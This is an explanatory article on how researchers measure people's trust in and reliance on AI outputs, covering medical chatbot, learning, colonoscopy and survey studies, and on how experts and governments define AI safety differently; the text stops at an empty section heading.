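# How trust in AI outputs is measured, and how experts and governments disagree about what AI safety means

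## What trust in AI and AI safety mean

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's belief that they can depend on what an AI system produces. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, though researchers, companies and governments disagree about which harms it covers. Psychologists and computer scientists study trust, mostly with experiments and questionnaires. Engineers, philosophers, lawyers and civil servants work on AI safety, and the British and American governments each founded an AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. Writers on both subjects give everyday words special meanings, and they do not always agree on those meanings.

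### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied people seeking medical advice from chatbots built on large language models, systems that have learned from huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Two participants typed very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can cause a sudden, severe headache and needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

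Trustworthiness is a property of the chatbot, namely whether it deserves to be believed on a medical question. Trust is a state of mind, the person's belief in the answer. Reliance is behaviour, such as going to hospital or going to bed because the chatbot advised it.

Later authors often return to the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people deal with automated systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust matters because nobody can fully understand a complex machine, so people need some other guide to when they should depend on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, concludes that questionnaires can measure trust because it is an attitude, but that measuring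 reliance requires observing what people do. For example, an experimenter can record a person's answer before and after the AI gives its advice, and count how often the person moves towards the advice.

A system's trustworthiness can be measured without users. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team graded 888 answers that four chatbots gave to 222 questions from patients. The team judged 5% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude unsafe, compared with 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are out of date. The study is still a clear example of measuring a system by itself, because nobody had to believe an answer or act on one.

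Trust, trustworthiness and reliance often occur without one another. People may distrust a trustworthy party or trust an untrustworthy one, as *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) points out, and *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) holds that trustworthiness influences trust without determining it. One of Bean and colleagues' participants explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", though apparent confidence is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is right. Another seems to have deliberately held back a detail and used it later to check the chatbot's suggestions. People can also rely on a system they trust little or not at all, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) takes as a sign that reliance and trust are separate. Somebody who doubts the chatbot may still go to hospital on its advice, because an unnecessary trip does less harm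 than an untreated bleed. Trust also varies with the task. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that philosophers and psychologists agree that the same person can trust a system for one job and distrust it for another.

Researchers usually want appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so more trust is not in itself an improvement. The participant who gets the bad advice and lies down in a dark room is over-relying, or following a wrong output. A participant who gets the good advice and ignores it by staying at home makes the opposite mistake. Scoring either mistake requires a known correct answer. Bean and colleagues had one because three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, but a person with a real headache has no such answer to check against. Some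 researchers call a match between trust and trustworthiness "calibrated trust". Calibration also has a narrower meaning, the match between stated confidence and how often an answer or forecast proves right.

Philosophers question whether anyone can trust a machine at all. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as they rely on other people, but no such agreement about trust. Accounts of trust between people usually base it on the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. A chatbot has abilities, but what its benevolence would consist of is much less clear. Researchers can run questionnaire studies without settling this, since people do report more or less confidence in chatbots, but what those reports measure is open to some debate.

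### The meanings of AI safety

Most of the argument about safety concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the term covers different models from one year to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms in roughly this way. The report is a research review that grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

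In its simplest sense, AI safety means that a system works as it should. A chatbot that invents a court ruling is unsafe in this sense, as is a coding assistant that writes faulty code. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) builds on this idea, defining a safe system as one that avoids unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. Some researchers therefore treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which tries to prevent dangerous failures in complex machinery.

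A system can also be very capable and pursue the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. Work on this problem is called alignment, which means getting systems to use their abilities in line with human intentions or values. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, and Bengio and colleagues note that they may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society.

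Discussions of alignment also raise the gravest fears about AI, which are loss of control and existential risk. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that control is hard to regain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The two overlap but are distinct. A loss of control could be local and cause only financial losses, and someone could create an existential risk by using AI to design a sufficiently deadly pathogen, even if the AI followed instructions throughout.

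That second case is an example of misuse, where the system does what its user wants and the danger comes from the user. Standard examples are fraud, cyberattacks and weapons development. Definitions of AI safety differ on whether it includes misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines safety as covering unintended harm only. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious misuse.

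A fourth meaning centres on social harms, including discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports on a February 2026 meeting where many participants, particularly those from developing countries, understood safety mainly as protection from harms that are already happening.

Governments have lately favoured a fifth meaning, the protection of the state. In 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The statement directs the center to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security and to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. "Security" is also ambiguous, because technical writing usually uses it to mean protecting an AI system from attack, while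 a defence ministry uses it to mean protecting the country.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus in practice about which topics count as AI safety. They favour a definition that covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

### One chatbot under five definitions

Suppose the chatbot from the headache example gives less urgent advice for the same symptoms when a user's name suggests that they belong to an ethnic minority. It learned this pattern from its training data, without anyone designing it to do so.

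| Meaning of AI safety | Is the biased chatbot a safety problem? |
|---|---|
| The system works reliably | Yes, if equal advice for equal symptoms is part of its intended function. A test that reports only average accuracy could miss the fault. |
| The system pursues what people intend | Probably, though the answer depends on whose intentions count. |
| Protection from misuse | No. Nobody is using the chatbot to do harm. |
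| Protection from social harms | Yes. This is a central case. |
| Protection of the state | No, unless something like a foreign government's tampering lies behind the pattern. |

In November 2023 the UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's published remit therefore no longer covered the same biased chatbot it had covered fifteen months earlier.

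It is harder to say how much the work itself changed. The minister responsible insisted that it would not, and the UK Parliament heard that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the minister assigned responsibility for bias to other programmes in the same department (Kyle, 2025). But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that it was unclear whether any plan remained to deal with such harms (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, 2025).

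### What depends on the definition

A testing institute with limited staff will build tests for the harms in its remit. A chatbot could pass every test of whether it helps people make chemical weapons while nobody checks whether it treats patients equally. Under a different remit, the institute might test for equal treatment and leave the weapons risk unchecked.

Scientific reviewers also have to choose which risks to cover. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. Their glossary still defines safety broadly enough to include a discriminatory chatbot. They said they narrowed the scope because analysis is needed where uncertainty is greatest and because other reviews cover the remaining risks. A government that read only the 2026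 edition could easily mistake the narrower scope for a judgement that the omitted problems had become less serious.

Definitions matter more directly in law, because they determine who has to do what. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for risks from the widespread use of AI across society, such as disruption to jobs, so the two definitions would produce quite different lists of risks.

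How a field is defined also affects who gets funding and status. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that a field's boundaries shape what researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them politicians treat as experts. The effect grows stronger once journals, conferences and funding bodies adopt the field's label. The definition of AI safety can therefore affect whether a government consulting on the subject invites a specialist in algorithmic discrimination. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) interprets the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as a sign that the country now puts speed and competitiveness ahead of long-term risk.

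### Where trust and safety meet

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) connect trust to safety in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, writing that an unreliable or misaligned system can do harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice. This holds well for a chatbot that only produces text, but less well for AI agents, which can run code or send messages themselves. An agent's mistake may do damage before anyone has had the chance to believe or doubt it.

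Whether misplaced trust is itself a safety problem is disputed, and the answer depends partly on whether safety is a property of the system alone or of the system together with its users. The medical experiment shows how much results can differ between the two. When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, partly because they left out symptoms. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but participants often did not include it in their final answer. They did not necessarily distrust the chatbots. Only 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, and participants may have been unable to pick out the right ones. A safety test of the chatbot alone would have recorded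 a good score for medical knowledge without detecting these problems, which is why Bean and colleagues want tests with real users before any public release.

Bengio and colleagues count misplaced trust among the risks of AI. They list automation bias, the habit of relying on automated outputs without enough scrutiny, as a threat to human autonomy. In one experiment they cite, which asked 2,784 participants to correct an AI's suggestions in an annotation task, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its errors. They also describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in control, even though no system rebels or escapes. On that view, over-reliance should be a high safety priority. But for an agency whose remit is weapons and cyberattacks, a patient who believes a wrong answer is another body's concern,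 perhaps a medical regulator's or a school's.

The evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of work, each with its own limits. Experiments show what people do with AI advice, but usually in invented situations where mistakes have little consequence for them. Surveys reach far more people but record only what they say. Where data are lacking, researchers use expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgements by a set procedure. One form is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, though this doesn't help with forecasts of human extinction. Studies of published papers show what researchers work on, which may differ from what worries them. In a scientific assessment, an appointed group reviews existing research to inform governments.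 Government documents record what a state has declared to be a safety problem, but not necessarily what its agencies do about it. In several of these kinds of work, a reported "consensus" can mean either that agreement among respondents passed a numerical threshold or that all participants accepted a common text.

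## Experiments on how people rely on and learn from AI answers

Most experiments on reliance use the same basic design. A participant answers a question alone, sees an AI system's answer, and then answers again. The experimenter attributes any change to the advice, although people sometimes change their minds on a second look without advice. Experiments on learning also need a later test that participants take without the AI.

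### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant travels:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, sees the AI's estimate of 60, and settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75. A participant who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who copies it scores 1. A group average of 0.5 is ambiguous, because it could mean that everyone split the difference or that half the group copied the AI and the other half ignored it.

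The formula does not include the true number of sweets in the jar. Moving from 40 to 55 cut the participant's error from 18 sweets to 3 if the jar holds 58, but raised it from 2 to 13 if the jar holds 42. A high weight of advice therefore shows that the AI influenced people, but whether that helped them depends on the quality of the advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes two rates that take correctness into account for questions with right and wrong answers. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often participants kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

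Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI on 50 questions, and one of the two is right each time. The AI is right on 30 of them, and the participant switches to its answer on 24, a switching rate of 24/30, or 0.8. The participant is right on the other 20 but keeps their answer on only 8, a rate of 8/20, or 0.4. This is over-reliance, since the participant gave up a correct answer on 12 of those 20 questions. They finish with 32 correct answers, two more than if they had copied the AI every time.

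A person can easily raise one rate at the expense of the other. Someone who always copies the AI scores 1 for switching and 0 for holding firm, someone who never listens scores the reverse, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 0.5 on both. In all three cases the rates add up to about 1, which means the person is not telling good advice from bad. The participant in the example does modestly better, with a total of 1.2.

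*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a trade-off of this kind. When the AI's explanations included examples, participants switched correctly more often than when the explanations only listed the features behind the AI's decision. But they held firm less often than participants who got no explanation, which a study measuring only switching would have missed. Both estimates are very imprecise. The improvement in switching could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the loss in holding firm from 1.0% to 24.6%.

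Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the person followed the AI. Those cases may still be harmful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they already agree with its conclusion. The paper deals with personal and moral advice, where there may be no objectively correct answer and so no way to calculate either rate.

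Questionnaires are a weak substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings account for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. The evidence may have made people doubtful, or doubtful people may have been more likely to look for it.

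### Whether readers can tell good answers from bad

To follow an AI only when it is right, people need some sign that it is right. With a chatbot, the main sign is the wording of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from the wording whether an answer is correct. They showed 301 US participants language models' answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct.

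The researchers also had the models' own probabilities, which participants never saw. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so for a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability it assigned to each of the letters A to D. For short trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

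They then compared people with models on two measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a reader gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right, and six of them are. The reader gives ten others a 50% chance, and five are right. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error is 15 points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

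The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while the readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. So the probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers. The readers were also worse calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy.

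In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. They also varied the length, from a bare statement of a few words to a median of 115 words for one of the models. Readers responded sensibly to the expressions of doubt, but longer explanations also made them more confident without helping them spot errors. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements.

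An obvious remedy is to have the chatbot sound unsure when its internal probability is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before.

This is probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell a person which answer is right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants followed the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Better-calibrated trust should be more useful to someone who can look the question up or ask a doctor.

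The choice of questions probably accounts for some of the readers' overconfidence. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants had no particular reason to expect such a hard set. This problem affects the finding about long explanations less, because participants saw long and short explanations for questions from the same pool.

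### People and AI compared with either alone

A person and an AI could in principle catch each other's mistakes and do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this effect in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone.

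The results depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

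Their suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The two rates of appropriate reliance show another reason. The participant who switches correctly 80% of the time and holds firm correctly 40% of the time beat blind copying by 32 answers to 30. If the AI improves and is right in 45 of the 50 disagreements, the same rates give the participant 36 of those 45 and 2 of the remaining 5, or 38 in total. Blind copying gets 45, so the participant now does worse than blind copying even though their judgement hasn't changed.

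Results varied widely around the average, and almost 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. People and AI did better together at creating things, such as texts and images, than at choosing between fixed options, although the gain for creative tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving people and AI the parts each did best, and their results were too uncertain to show whether that works better.

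These experiments also mostly predate today's chatbots, so they are best read as history, but the same pattern has appeared in newer work. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots did far worse than the same chatbots alone. That shortfall is much bigger than the one in the hotel reviews, but part of it arose because participants left out symptoms before they had any advice to judge.

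Designers have often tried to improve reliance by having the AI explain its answers or display its confidence. Neither made a significant difference to performance in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. However, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase reliance on language models and that expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. But if people follow an AI more or less often regardless of whether it is right, they gain on some questions and lose on others.

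In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that combined several types of input, and some also got explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI somewhat more often, whether it was right or wrong, rather than improving their judgement. When an AI is usually right, following it more often is enough to raise the overall score.

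The same experiment compared a single combined recommendation with advice broken down by type of input. People overrode wrong advice measurably less often when it was broken down. This may be surprising, since seeing the parts separately should make conflicts between them easier to notice.

### Learning with AI and performing without it

Marks earned with a chatbot's help are a poor measure of learning, because a student who copies its solution can hand in the same homework as one who works through the solution until they understand it. To measure learning, researchers have to test everyone without the chatbot and compare the students who had access to it earlier with those who never did. The comparison group is essential because most students improve at least a little with any kind of practice.

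The best-known experiment of this type, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model. The researchers instructed GPT Tutor to give hints without revealing the answer, and gave it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

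| Condition during practice | Average practice mark | Average exam mark, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | about 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised pupils' practice marks by nearly half but lowered their exam marks by about five points, a relative drop of 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks but had no detectable effect on exam marks.

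Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base harmed pupils mainly because they used it as a "crutch". It could also have taught them wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it the pupils' most common request, which was simply for the answer. But its errors of logic, which badly hurt practice marks on the affected problems, had no significant effect on marks for the matching exam problems. The "crutch" explanation is plausible, and the pupils' requests for answers support it. GPT Tutor's success is harder to interpret because, unlike GPT Base, it both withheld answers and had the correct ones, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

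Pupils who used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much an AI tool has taught them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test with programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people who regularly used the Python programming language but had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging (finding faults in code), the skill a person most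 needs to check an AI's work.

The 17-point gap in this study is much larger than the 17% drop in the Turkish one. Relative to the spread of marks among people without AI, the Turkish pupils' drop was roughly 0.2 standard deviations and the programmers' gap was about 0.7, though the second figure is much less certain because each group had only 26 people. Both authors did the work at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result at least runs against the company's commercial interest.

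The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The people who worked without it ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why that group learned more. They expect the loss of learning to be greater with AI agents, which do more of the work without being asked.

Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in different ways. The four participants who left the coding entirely to the assistant were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors. They took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about the result, and they averaged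 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. People who ask conceptual questions may be better or more curious programmers, so the recordings do not show that anyone would score higher by copying their habits.

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool, including ChatGPT, and the others could use none. The students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Only 68% of them used it, which suggests that the effect on those who did was larger than the average.

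The difference from the programming study may come from what each experiment encouraged people to do. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them a good reason to delegate work to the AI. Contractor and Reyes told students to study as they would for a college assignment and tied their payment to their results, which gave them a good reason to ask the AI questions as they prepared for the test. These students used the AI most often to explain concepts, and those with access spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. This explanation remains a guess because neither experiment varied the incentives, and the experiments also differed in subject, tests and type of participant.

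*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several more trials, with mixed results. In one study of 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on knowledge. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved performance at the time but reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, with the harm concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Help that a teacher could have written seems safer. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on mathematics problems. Those who saw help that ChatGPT had written in advance improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Participants could not ask the chatbot to do the problem for them, which was the main mistake the Turkish pupils made.

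Together, the trials make it hard to claim that AI generally helps or harms learning. There is better evidence that people learn less when they have the AI produce the answer, since this fits the results for the Turkish pupils, the programmers and the 1,222 participants, but only some of that evidence comes from random assignment. Bastani and colleagues randomised access to a tool that withheld answers, whereas most comparisons between styles of use rely on how participants chose to use the AI.

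### Whether doctors lose skills

People who use AI may lose skills they already have, as well as fail to learn new ones. The most discussed evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

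Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

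Unlike the learning trials, this study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. Workload, for example, rose from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors with more patients may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

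Another of the study's results is hard to explain by lost skill alone. In the later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. If skill had declined only in examinations without the software, the rate with it should have been higher than the old rate, as it has been in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. The figures would also look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

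A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. For the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but there was no significant lasting change after adjusting for differences between patients.

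These results may be compatible with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may exist only while people use the software regularly, then wear off. That would look more like reduced attention among doctors used to AI help than a loss of skill. It would still matter on days when a hospital's software was down. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to allow for a modest decline, though not one as large as the Polish study found, to the extent that the two measures are comparable.

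Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six people. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm that deskilling happens. The evidence so far justifies concern and further trials, but it hardly supports a firm claim that AI makes doctors worse.

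### Older models, low stakes and rarer errors

Apart from the colonoscopies, where a missed growth can be fatal, most of these experiments had low stakes. Participants in the confidence study earned $5 or $8 for judging 40 answers on subjects that mostly didn't affect them. People deciding what to do about their own chest pain might check answers more carefully, or might be frightened enough to accept the first confident one, and trivia questions can't show which. The experiments were also short. The programmers had at most 35 minutes with an unfamiliar library, and the undergraduates' follow-up came after one week, while people at work may use the same assistant daily for years.

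People recruited online may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% of participants in the next pilot still did. The researchers then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, a study could easily underestimate the difference between working with AI and without it.

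The experiments also used old models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which later models have far surpassed. The tool that got half of the Turkish pupils' problems wrong is not much like a current one. The age of the model may matter less for learning than for reliance. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between model versions. That makes some sense, as a pupil can copy a correct solution just as easily as a wrong one. But the meta-analysis compared ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4, and it provides no evidence about agents that can complete an entire assignment.

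Results on reliance should shift further as AI becomes more accurate. The calculation with the 50 disagreements suggests that a person's interventions will more often make things worse, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest the same. Over-reliance also becomes harder to study. In a session of 40 questions, an AI that is right half the time makes 20 mistakes, while one that is right 95% of the time makes 2, far too few to estimate how often a participant resists the AI's wrong answers. Experimenters can choose harder questions to produce more errors, as Steyvers and colleagues did, but participants who keep seeing mistakes may become more watchful than they would be with an assistant that has been right every day for a month.

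## Surveys of public trust in AI across countries

Surveys can compare attitudes across dozens of countries, whereas most experiments on reliance take place in only one. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such surveys, which questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries online. A University of Melbourne team ran it between November 2024 and January 2025, with some of the funding from the consulting firm KPMG.

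The survey measured trust with seven questions about willingness, such as how willing respondents were to rely on an AI system's output, to share information about themselves with it, and simply to "trust AI systems". Answers ran from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing), with 4 as neutral. Of the respondents, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither.

In countries the International Monetary Fund classifies as emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Nigeria had the highest figure, 79%, and Finland the lowest, 25%. Exceptions to the pattern included Norway and Spain, advanced economies where more than half of people were willing to trust AI, and Poland, an emerging economy where only 41% were.

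Use followed a similar pattern. In emerging economies, 80% of people said they intentionally used AI tools regularly, compared with 58% in advanced economies. These figures include people who used AI once every few months. Only 38% of all respondents used it at least weekly.

### Who answers an online survey

Gillespie and colleagues recruited respondents through commercial online survey panels. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, as did 78% in Nigeria, compared with 31% in Germany, so the Indian and Nigerian samples were not typical of those countries' populations.

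*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In early 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate samples in the United States. Interviewers telephoned people in most of the richer countries and met them face to face in ten others, including India and Nigeria. Only 46% of Indian adults and 61% of Nigerian adults had heard or read even a little about AI. In the Melbourne team's samples from a few months earlier, 92% of respondents in both India and Nigeria said they used AI.

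The Melbourne team adjusted for differences in age and education, and the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained. But this adjustment can only compare similar respondents, such as Indian graduates with German graduates. It can't account for the opinions of people who never join an online panel, who make up a large part of India's population.

Pew's results support the pattern only loosely. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 19% in India and 24% in Nigeria. But the share in Brazil (48%) was almost as high as in the United States, Kenya and Sweden had the same share (31%), and South Korea had the lowest (16%). This is an imperfect check because concern is not the opposite of trust.

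### Possible reasons for higher trust

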